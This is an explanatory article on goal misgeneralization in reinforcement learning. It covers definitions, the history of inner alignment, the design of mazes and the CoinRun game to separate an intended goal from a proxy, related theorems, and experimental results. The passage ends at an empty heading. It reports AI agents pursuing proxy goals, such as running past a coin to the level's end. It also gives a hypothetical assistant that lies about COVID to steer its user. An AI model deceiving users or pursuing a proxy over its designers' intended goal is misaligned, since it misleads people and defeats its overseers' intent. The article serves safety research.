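# Building minimal demonstrations of goal misgeneralization by separating the intended goal from a proxy

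## What is goal misgeneralization, and why demonstrate it in a small environment?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system, in situations unlike those of its training, keeps the skills it learned but uses them to bring about something its designers did not want. It differs from ordinary incompetence, in which the skills break down, and from the effect of a badly chosen training signal, in which the system does what its designers rewarded but they rewarded the wrong thing. In the best-known case, an agent in a simple video game had always found a coin at the right-hand end, and it kept running there after researchers moved the coin.

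### Training by reward

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, the surroundings change, and the agent sometimes receives a number called a *reward*. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In games and mazes, a generator usually creates the *levels*. Each level is one instance of the game or maze, such as a maze with its walls and objects placed, and training on many levels keeps the agent from memorizing a single route.

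*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Each request from Alice starts an episode, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 if it arranges a meeting in the place she would prefer, and 0 otherwise. The *intended goal*, which this reward correctly specifies, is to arrange meetings where Alice prefers to have them. The assistant is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice likes to meet her friends in restaurants, so an assistant that simply books restaurants receives the same reward. Booking a restaurant is a *proxy goal*, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour during training. When the pandemic begins, Alice wants video calls instead. A change like this, between the situations seen in training and those met later, is a *distribution shift*, and after this one the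 two goals call for different behaviour.

### Three ways to go wrong

The assistant may break. Suppose the pandemic brings a new calendar program with an unfamiliar layout, and the assistant sends invitations for dates that do not exist. This is a *capability failure*, in which the assistant loses its competence and behaves incoherently.

The fault may instead lie in the reward. If the designers had rewarded each confirmed booking, an assistant that reserved four tables for one lunch would collect four rewards and be doing well by the standard they chose. This is *reward misspecification*, and it can appear even in situations the assistant encountered in training.

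In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, a scheduling assistant can still find a table, pick a time and hold a fluent conversation. But when Alice asks for a video call, it persuades her to meet at the restaurant instead by falsely claiming that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID.

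The training reward offers a rough test for telling the last two faults apart. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) explain in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on. The four tables earn four points, while the unwanted restaurant earns none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, since designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it.

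Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single trained agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres correctly, so the agent can earn reward by following it. The capability failure occurred when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Goal misgeneralization occurred when they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around every obstacle and kept following the new bot despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. It ended with a total well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have left it with 0 or 1.

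Differences of this size are the main reason the failure has its own name. Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence can cause accidents, such as when a car fails to brake, but that a capable agent with the wrong objective can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their claim is about the worst possible damage, not the typical case. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) concluded that making a system more robust is not always an improvement, and that for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be better than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

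The line between capability failure and goal misgeneralization is less clear than the examples suggest. A reader of *2-D Robustness* asked why an image classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda has lost a capability rather than the objective of classifying pandas accurately. The reply was that no fully principled division exists, but that people can often tell in practice, for instance by checking what a little further training does. Shah and colleagues built a similar idea into their definition. They count a system as capable of a task if quick tuning would get it to do the task well, an account they call provisional, and they require that a system showing goal misgeneralization be capable of the *intended* goal in the new situation. Koch and colleagues' original definition requires only that the agent act capably while appearing to optimize something else. An assistant that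 keeps booking restaurants because it has no way to place a video call would show goal misgeneralization under Koch and colleagues' definition but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

An agent can learn a goal its designer didn't intend even when the reward is exactly right, because training scores behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour.

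Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a compact illustration. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is

O_base = 1 if it reached a door, 0 otherwise.

Compare a reward that nobody intended:

O_alt = 1 if it reached something red, 0 otherwise.

As long as the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, the two formulas give the same reward for every step the agent could take. The training algorithm would therefore make the same adjustments under either formula, so further training in those mazes cannot favour doors over redness. The formulas give different rewards when the doors are blue and the red objects are not doors. An agent that then goes to the blue door has generalized as intended, while one that reliably navigates to the red objects has kept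 its skill at mazes but pursued the proxy goal.

Shah and colleagues describe the general case using two settings of the same network, θ₁ and θ₂, which give the policies f(θ₁) and f(θ₂). Both policies may score well on the training data yet differ on the test data, where one may score very badly. Which policy training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to learn one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. The feedback is correct but incomplete, because more than one goal fits it.

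Koch and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a hard problem because the true reward can't be identified from training. If training never separated doors from redness, the data could not show which one the agent should pursue. They accept that the agent has, in that sense, done nothing wrong, but this does not reassure them. The ambiguity would matter little if designers could list every feature that stayed constant during training and vary each one, but Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can. Alice's designers did not think of a pandemic, and the same training data also reflected a world in which no major world war was under way and clean water was cheap in rich countries.

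### How the idea got its name

People have discussed the problem informally since at least 2016. Work by Hubinger and colleagues in June 2019 prompted the later experiments, though its subject was narrower. They asked what happens when training produces a network that is itself an *optimizer*, meaning that it searches internally through possible plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They called this *mesa-optimization*. They used *inner alignment* for the problem of matching the inner objective to the training objective, and *outer alignment* for the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. They illustrated the idea with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, though humans may decide to have no children. They meant the analogy to be evocative and warned that it would not survive close scrutiny.

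Neither the analogy nor the thought experiment about red doors showed whether a real network would do any of this. In September 2019, Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each posted a proposed test to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. Hubinger suggested training an agent to reach the end of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end, then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail altogether, find the end, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. Three days later, Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training, chests are plentiful and keys scarce, so an agent that pursues only keys will run into enough chests to do well. At test time the proportions are reversed. Barnett compared this to human appetite, which formed when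 calories were scarce and persists now that they are not.

Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, doubted that existing networks would learn sufficiently general skills in such a simple environment. If they didn't, a larger maze would produce only a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

Hubinger also expected that the agent would need to perform some kind of internal search, which others disputed. In *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020), Barnett described a lunar lander trained on landing pads that are always red. Its policy could be a short list of fixed rules, such as firing the thrusters one way if red ground lies to the left and another way if it lies directly below. This lander would do no search but would still fly competently into a red crater. Hubinger replied that such a list can itself count as an objective, and that capabilities robust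 enough to be seriously dangerous probably do require optimization, though he remained uncertain. In the discussion of *Is the Term Mesa Optimizer Too Narrow?* (2019), Shah argued that the case for risk depends only on capabilities carrying over to a new situation while the objective does not, and that it never depended on search.

If an agent needed an internal search to have a goal, a developer could hope to find the objective inside the network and check it. But an agent made of rules may contain no such objective. Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both define goal misgeneralization broadly, without requiring an internal search or even an internal representation of a goal. In their sense, attributing a goal to an agent means describing its behaviour in a way that fits and helps to predict it.

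Koch and colleagues ran the experiments in 2021, including versions of both September proposals, and presented them as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of the problem, which they called *objective robustness failure*. When they revised the paper in 2022, they adopted Shah's suggested name, *goal misgeneralization*, because it was harder to confuse with reward misspecification and because one phenomenon did not need two terms. The published version is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. Older texts may call the same failure an inner alignment failure or malign generalization, though some use these terms only for agents with internal search.

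### What a small demonstration is for

Small environments were already an established tool of safety research. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* introduced nine gridworlds, which are grids of squares that an agent moves across, and gave each one a performance function separate from the ordinary reward. Small environments are useful for demonstrating goal misgeneralization because the designer knows the reward completely. In a maze, the reward is a line of code, so the designer can check whether it caused a failure. This is harder with a model like InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues examined a case in which it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. That might be goal misgeneralization, if training had rewarded informative answers to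 innocent questions and rarely covered harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded this kind of advice, in which case the fault lies in the reward. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

Such a demonstration serves first as an existence proof. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete Experiments in Inner Alignment*, hoped that a clear example would help to persuade people that the problem was real, and much of that persuasion has since come from the coin example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still use it to explain how an AI system can become misaligned. An existence proof shows that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples cannot show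 how likely it is in practice.

A small environment can also be used to test remedies, because it is easy to see whether a proposed training method sends the agent to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), from the company Aligned AI, presented an agent designed to extend an underdefined goal correctly to new situations in the coin game, and concluded that the problem is solvable. One simplified game is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used gridworlds, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. It compared standard training with methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. Those methods made the failure less common but did not always eliminate it.

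Hubinger also wanted the experiments in order to learn which proxy goals networks tend to pick up and in what circumstances. Finding this out takes many training runs that differ in one respect at a time, such as the size of the network or the position of an object. Each of Koch and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, which was short enough for them to repeat the training with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of cases.

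## How do you build an environment in which the goal and the proxy coincide, then separate?

The basic design has one reward and two kinds of level. The reward is based on the intended goal and never changes. In one kind of level the intended goal and the proxy call for the same behaviour, and in the other they conflict. The designer trains the agent mostly or entirely on levels where the goals agree, then tests it on levels where they conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this design in the most detail, with three mouse mazes and a proof of when it allows goal misgeneralization.

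### Building the levels

Start by writing both goals as reward functions. In the maze Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, or after 128 steps. The two rewards are

R_intended = 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, 0 otherwise

R_proxy = 1 the first time the mouse enters the top left corner, 0 otherwise.

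The designer trains the agent only on R_intended. R_proxy is used to sort the levels and, after training, to score the agent on the unintended goal. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so the best policy for either goal takes a shortest path.

The next step is to list every feature that marks the rewarded object during training, because any feature that never varies could become the proxy. In the training version of CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A test that moves only the coin separates it from the end and the wall, but those two still coincide, so that test alone cannot show whether an agent is heading right or for the wall. Features are easier to list when the objects differ in several ways. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which the goal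 is an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, chosen from three colours and four shapes. For an agent trained on red crosses, a test level with a red ring and a blue cross would separate colour from shape.

The designer then writes a generator for levels in which the goals agree. For Cheese in the Corner, it puts the cheese in the top left corner, turns each remaining square into a wall with 25 per cent probability, and places the mouse on a free square. A second generator makes the levels in which the goals conflict. It places walls in the same way but puts the cheese on any free square. The cheese occasionally lands in the corner by chance, and the goals still agree in those levels, which slightly weakens the test.

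The other two mazes follow the same plan:

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels where they agree | Levels where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on any free square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
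| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys, with some credit for chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Keys and Chests separates the goal from the proxy least cleanly of the three, because the mouse needs keys to open chests and even a perfect chest-opener collects some. The goals conflict mainly because a mouse that detours to pick up all ten keys opens its three chests later than it could have. The numbers of keys and chests are well chosen, though, since each chest uses up one key and the mouse can therefore open at most three chests in either kind of level.

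Everything else, including the size of the maze, should stay the same, so that the test requires only skills taught in training. Even a careful design leaves small differences. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of the levels where the goals agree but only about 7 per cent of those where they conflict, because a corner is easier to wall off than a square in the middle. This difference is harmless because it makes the test levels slightly easier for a mouse that seeks cheese, so it cannot explain a lower score.

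A more important difference is that a mouse trained with cheese always in the top left gets less practice at travelling down and to the right. If it ignores cheese near the bottom of the maze, it may lack the skill to get there as well as the right goal. Cheese on a Dish avoids this problem because the cheese and the dish appear all over the maze during training.

The reward must also stay correct once the cheese moves, or the designer will have built a case of reward misspecification.

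### Sorting levels into two classes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn "agree" and "conflict" into exact definitions. Call a policy *best* for a goal in a level if no other policy earns a higher average reward for that goal there. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

{best policies for the proxy} ⊆ {best policies for the intended goal},

which means that every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the intended goal. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one best policy for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable score on the intended goal. The number C, which is zero or more, sets how large the shortfall must be. When C is zero, every level belongs to one class or the other. When C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there costs something but not enough.

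These definitions are asymmetric because the agent trains on only one of the two goals. They depend on whether a proxy-seeking policy ever loses reward during training, not on whether a cheese-seeking policy would do badly at reaching corners.

If walls seal off the cheese but leave the path to the corner open, no policy can earn any cheese, so all policies tie for best on the intended goal, including going to the corner. The level is non-distinguishing even if the cheese is far from the corner, and training in it teaches the mouse nothing about which to prefer. If walls instead seal off the corner and leave the cheese within reach, all policies tie for best on the proxy. This level is distinguishing because one of those policies, sitting still, earns no cheese. Swapping the roles of the two goals would reverse both classifications.

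The level with the sealed corner also shows why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. Going to the cheese is another best policy for the proxy there, so training would penalize some proxy-seeking policies but not all. To count levels in their experiments, they used a simpler check that is nearly always right, which for this maze was whether the cheese was outside the corner.

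The *distinguishing share*, α, is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing. The designer sets α by drawing each training level from the conflict generator with probability α and from the agreement generator otherwise. The share of distinguishing levels at test time, β, must be larger than α. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1, so the agent almost never meets a conflict in training but almost always meets one afterwards. Langosco and colleagues mostly used α = 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested their agents only on levels from the conflict generator.

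### When training cannot rule out the proxy

Real training rarely finds a perfect policy. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues then gives a condition for trouble:

If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that scores within ε of the best training score is optimal for the proxy at test time and scores more than β × C below the best test score on the intended goal.

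Take Cheese in the Corner with the cheese in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels, so that α = 0.01. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the mouse can always reach both the cheese and the corner, and ignore the small discount for delay. A policy that always finds the cheese scores 1. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average training score of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

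(The true figure is slightly higher, because the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by chance along the way.) If training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it can produce this policy. When the cheese is always somewhere else, β is 1 and the same policy scores about 0. If the cheese moved in only half of the test levels, the policy would score about 0.5.

The proof generalizes this arithmetic by constructing a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. By definition, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, since scores run from 0 to 1, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the policy performs well enough to be a possible outcome of training. At test time, it can lose more than C in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share β of the test levels.

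The condition also holds when α and ε are both zero. In that case, as with the red doors, even a perfect training score does not rule out the proxy.

Raising α above ε rules out the policy that always goes to the corner, but it does not guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the corner policy scores 0.95 and is no longer good enough. But a policy that finds the cheese in most places and ignores it in others, missing it in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is still within the margin.

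Theorem 1 shows only that the failure is possible, not how likely it is. The policy that always finds the cheese also passes, with a higher score, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did not model the inductive bias that would favour one policy over another. In their experiments, standard training did produce proxy-seeking agents when distinguishing levels were rare. Their remedy relies on the corner policy having high regret in distinguishing levels, however rare those levels are.

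### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues had earlier proposed that an experiment must meet two conditions before goal misgeneralization can appear. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test time.

Without enough variety in training, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with generated levels, which Langosco and colleagues later adapted for their experiments. In one of the paper's tests, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels and had to complete each level to reach the next. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then chose levels at random, almost nothing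 the agents had learned carried over.

Memorization can look like goal misgeneralization. If a mouse has memorized one route to the corner of one maze, and the designer moves the cheese but not the walls, the mouse will still reach the corner and look like a skilled navigator with the wrong goal. The designer can tell the two apart by testing the mouse on new wall layouts, where a memorized route would fail.

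The second condition follows from the definition of goal misgeneralization. An agent pursuing the proxy would have received less reward in training if the proxy did not correlate with the intended goal, and it would do no harm at test time if the two never separated.

Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak, since almost every real problem needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But the conditions do not guarantee goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained under both may still learn the intended goal.

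In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes the maze as a stack of grids, or *channels*, which mark the positions of the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. When the dish had one channel, like the cheese, agents were fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization even if training rarely separated the two objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a clearer failure, so in their main experiments they gave the dish six identical channels, which made it more prominent in the input and biased the network towards it. Both versions had varied mazes and a proxy that separated from the goal at test time, but standard training was much more prone to the failure in the version with extra channels. The maze is therefore useful for studying the failure and comparing remedies, but it is poor evidence that agents learn to pursue proxies when the input doesn't favour them.

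Chance can also determine which feature an agent prefers. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze where the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. They found that repeating the same training with only the seed changed could change the agent's preference.

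### Goal-environment ambiguity

A more recent definition, of *goal-environment ambiguity*, applies beyond mazes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they ask whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it believes. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, under every set of conditions used in training, exactly the same policies are best for both.

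This is stricter than the definition of a non-distinguishing level, because every best policy for either goal must also be a best policy for the other. The maze with the sealed cheese and the open corner is non-distinguishing but fails this stricter test, since sitting still is a best policy for the cheese but not for the corner. A training set that always has the cheese in the corner is ambiguous in the new sense, but one that has it there 99 per cent of the time is not, because a perfect policy for the cheese would behave differently from one for the corner in the remaining 1 per cent. The second training set is still covered by Theorem 1, which allows for imperfect training.

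For the ambiguous case, Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may return an agent that pursues the second goal. They assume that the method might return any agent that behaves perfectly in training, and that in some new situation every best policy for the second goal does very badly on the intended one. Their proof considers an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also perfect on the intended goal throughout training, so the method might return it, but it fails in the new situation. As with Theorem 1, the result shows only that this may happen. A designer could avoid it by adding training situations that break the ambiguity, or by using a method that favours the intended goal among equally successful agents.

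One example is a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the training data fit two goals: predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say. The two goals separate when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### Pixels, levels, cost and seeds

The designer has to decide what the agent will see. Procgen agents receive colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the 2026 mazes with coloured shapes use 128 by 128. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a symbolic grid of 15 by 15 squares, including the border, in which each channel records where something is.

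Images are closer than symbolic grids to ordinary machine-learning problems, but they can contain features that the designer forgot to list. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the apparent preference for colour over shape to agents that detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, a choice the researchers considered arbitrary. With a symbolic grid, the designer knows exactly what goes into the network. The mazes are also simple enough to solve exactly. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the best possible score by checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. But a grid may offer no natural reason to prefer the proxy, as the extra dish channels illustrate.

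An agent trained on too few levels can memorize them and then fail on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, compared nine agents, each trained on a different number of levels. Those trained on fewer than 4,000 did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Across the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They recommend 500 levels for routine comparisons of how well agents generalize, but a demonstration of goal misgeneralization needs more, because the agent must be competent in new levels to show that it has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels. With a fast level generator, there is no need to fix a number, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels throughout standard training.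 The network must also be large enough, as the smallest one that Cobbe and colleagues tried almost completely failed to learn the games.

Training is now fast enough that experiments are easy to repeat. In 2019, training on a Procgen game for 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and the easier setting needed 25 million steps and about 3 hours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 200 million steps in their simpler mazes in about 40 minutes, partly because they had a newer processor. Their main experiments still took about 1,200 processor-hours, because they compared several training methods at many values of α and repeated each run.

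A generator builds each level from a random number, and the test levels should come from numbers that training never used. It helps to include both levels where the goal and the proxy agree and levels where they conflict. The first kind shows whether the agent's skills carry over to unfamiliar wall layouts, and the second shows which of the two it pursues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 256 of each. An agent that fails on both kinds has probably just memorized its training levels.

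Results also vary with the seed of the training run. Cobbe and colleagues compared scores averaged over three or four seeds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents for each setting of Cheese in the Corner. Even eight may be too few to find rare behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some of their 1,000 agents behaved very differently from the rest in unfamiliar levels, although the agents differed only in seed.

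## What happened in the CoinRun, maze and key-collection experiments?

The first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization used three games adapted from the Procgen suite: a platform game with a coin, a maze with cheese, and a maze with keys and chests. After agents learned to play each game well, the researchers tested them on new levels with the position or number of objects changed. Koch and colleagues ran all three experiments, and the 2022 version of their paper, by Langosco and colleagues, adds a closer study of the coin-game agent.

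### Training the agents

All the agents learned through *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky batch of games does not undo earlier learning. Koch and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

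The network was *convolutional*, meaning it detects the same small visual patterns in every part of an image. It received one picture of the game at a time and had no memory, so the same picture always produced the same action probabilities. Such an agent can react to a coin on the screen but can't remember one it passed moments earlier. The lack of memory mattered little in ordinary play, since Cobbe and colleagues found that networks with and without memory scored about equally well in the standard Procgen games.

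### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past saws, pacing enemies and deadly gaps. In the training levels, a coin is always at the far right. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time.

In training, the episode stopped when the agent touched the coin at the end of the level, so a trained agent has almost no experience of standing there with nothing left to do.

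Koch and colleagues tested the agent on newly generated levels that it had never played, with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed it and carried on to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles on the way. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a new agent on the same game and showed it jumping over a coin in the middle of a level.

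If there is no coin at the far end, the episode continues when the agent gets there, and the agent has plenty of time to go back. In Shah and colleagues' videos of their own coin-game agents, the episode eventually times out with no reward. *CoinRun*, the Aligned AI paper introduced earlier, describes an agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. No obstacle explains this behaviour, and a lack of memory doesn't either, because the coin was still on the screen.

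An agent may miss the coin because it dies on a saw or gets stuck before reaching it, which isn't evidence that it learned the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues therefore counted these episodes separately, as capability failures, and counted an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels, which made goal misgeneralization less common.

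The two outcomes can be hard to tell apart. In one level of *CoinRun*, the standard agent stays on the left, apparently unable to get past some monsters. This looks like a lack of skill, but the coin is close enough to reach with one jump, and collecting it would end the episode before the monsters mattered. A different agent, which had learned to go for coins, made the jump. The standard agent was stuck partly because it was heading for the far end, which required getting past the monsters.

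### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them. Aligned AI trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and steps as the original experiment, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. *CoinRun* reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. That figure alone could also describe an agent that pursues coins but sometimes fails to reach them.

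The layout of the game explains much of the number. A CoinRun level is a long strip, so an agent crossing it from left to right passes through much of the area where a coin can be. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier trained a policy that received no information from the screen, and used it to set 5 out of 10 as the trivially achievable score for ordinary CoinRun. The only reward is 10 for the coin, so a score of 5 means that the policy reached the far end in about half the levels.

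A better test is to make the coin invisible. The researchers remove it from the picture but leave it in the level, so the agent still earns the reward if it touches the coin. It can't aim at something it can't see, so any coins that it collects are accidents. The effect of seeing the coin is then

effect = (success rate with a visible coin) − (success rate with an invisible coin).

A positive number means the agent steers towards coins at least some of the time. A number near zero means the coin makes no difference on average. The number could be negative if the agent treated coins as obstacles and jumped over them. The same agent plays both kinds of level, so its skill at dodging saws affects both rates and largely cancels out.

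Shah and colleagues ran this control when they replicated the experiment. They chose the coin's horizontal position at random and let it drop onto something solid. Their agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, and the researchers concluded that the agents had been hitting the coin by chance on their way to the end of the level.

In the 2022 version, the original team's control showed that the agents missed a visible coin less often than they would have if they were hitting coins only by accident, which suggests that seeing the coin had some influence on them. The table lists these two results beside Aligned AI's, which came from a different comparison.

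| Experiment | Training | Comparison | Result with a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | PPO, no memory, 100,000 levels | Invisible coin | Agents missed the visible coin less often than the comparison would suggest |
| Shah and colleagues | V-MPO, memory, about 100 million levels | Invisible coin | Nearly identical reward |
| *CoinRun* | 100,000 levels | A program that only moves and jumps to the right | 59.13 per cent of coins, against 55.50 per cent |

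The first two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and trained on about a thousand times as many levels. They measured average reward, which falls whenever an agent dies, whereas Koch and colleagues counted how often agents missed the coin. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

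The replication averaged its results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes, so it does not depend on one unusual agent. It is good evidence that an agent can learn to play CoinRun well even if seeing the coin has almost no effect on its score, but it does not show that every agent is like this. The original result is a reason to say only that agents *generally* ignore the coin, since some may still have a weak tendency to go for it.

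Aligned AI's comparison is less controlled than making the coin invisible. Its baseline was a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The trained agent beat this baseline by 3.63 percentage points, but unlike the program, it also avoids monsters and lava, so some or all of the difference could come from surviving longer.

*CoinRun* also reports a score for the company's own agent, which helps put this gap in proportion. That agent received one piece of human guidance, a choice between two images showing what the reward might be for. After practising in levels with moved coins, it collected 71.70 per cent of them. Only about 16 points separated this agent, which went for the coin, from a program that ran blindly to the right, and the standard agent's score was a little over a fifth of the way from the program's to the company agent's.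 The paper was promoting the company's algorithm, but the standard agent's score does not depend on how well that algorithm works. The percentages can't be compared directly with those of the original experiment, because a member of the original team confirmed to Aligned AI that it had used a different baseline.

### What the critic learned

The agent's behaviour shows that it does not pursue the coin, but not what it learned instead, so the 2022 version examined the agent's internals.

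PPO trains a network with two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* gives a single number that estimates the reward still to come. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action went better than expected. For example, if the critic's estimate rises from 6 to 7 after the agent jumps, PPO makes the actor more likely to jump in similar situations.

The critic matters only during training. When the trained agent plays, the actor alone chooses every action, so nothing in the game corrects any mismatch between the two.

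Even a perfect critic would give higher values further to the right in the training levels. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 300 steps is worth

10 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4

now, and the value climbs towards 10 as the agent approaches. The risk of dying on the way lowers the earlier values further. High values near the end of a level are therefore no sign of a fault. The question is whether they depend on the coin.

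Koch and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin had no statistically significant effect at any stage. The critic had learned to predict reward from the agent's position near the end, which worked as long as the coin was always there.

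The researchers also made *attribution maps*, which show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of images. The maps sometimes appeared to show saws raising the estimated reward, which makes little sense, so the researchers looked only at the strength of each response, not its direction. They concluded that the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

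*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of another CoinRun agent, used similar tools to identify the objects the agent detected and how they influenced its critic and actor. By contrast, this agent's critic seemed to respond favourably to the coin in ordinary levels. But when the original goal-misgeneralization team placed the same agent in levels with a moved coin, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had.

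The two findings are compatible. If a coin has always been beside the end wall, a network may respond to the whole scene, coin included, without responding to a coin on its own somewhere else. An attribution map from the training levels can therefore make an agent look as if it has learned the right goal. The comparison is flawed, though, because the older agent learned on an earlier release of CoinRun, which, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, showed information about the agent's speed on the screen. The new levels didn't show this, so the coin was not the only thing that had changed.

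### Through the wall

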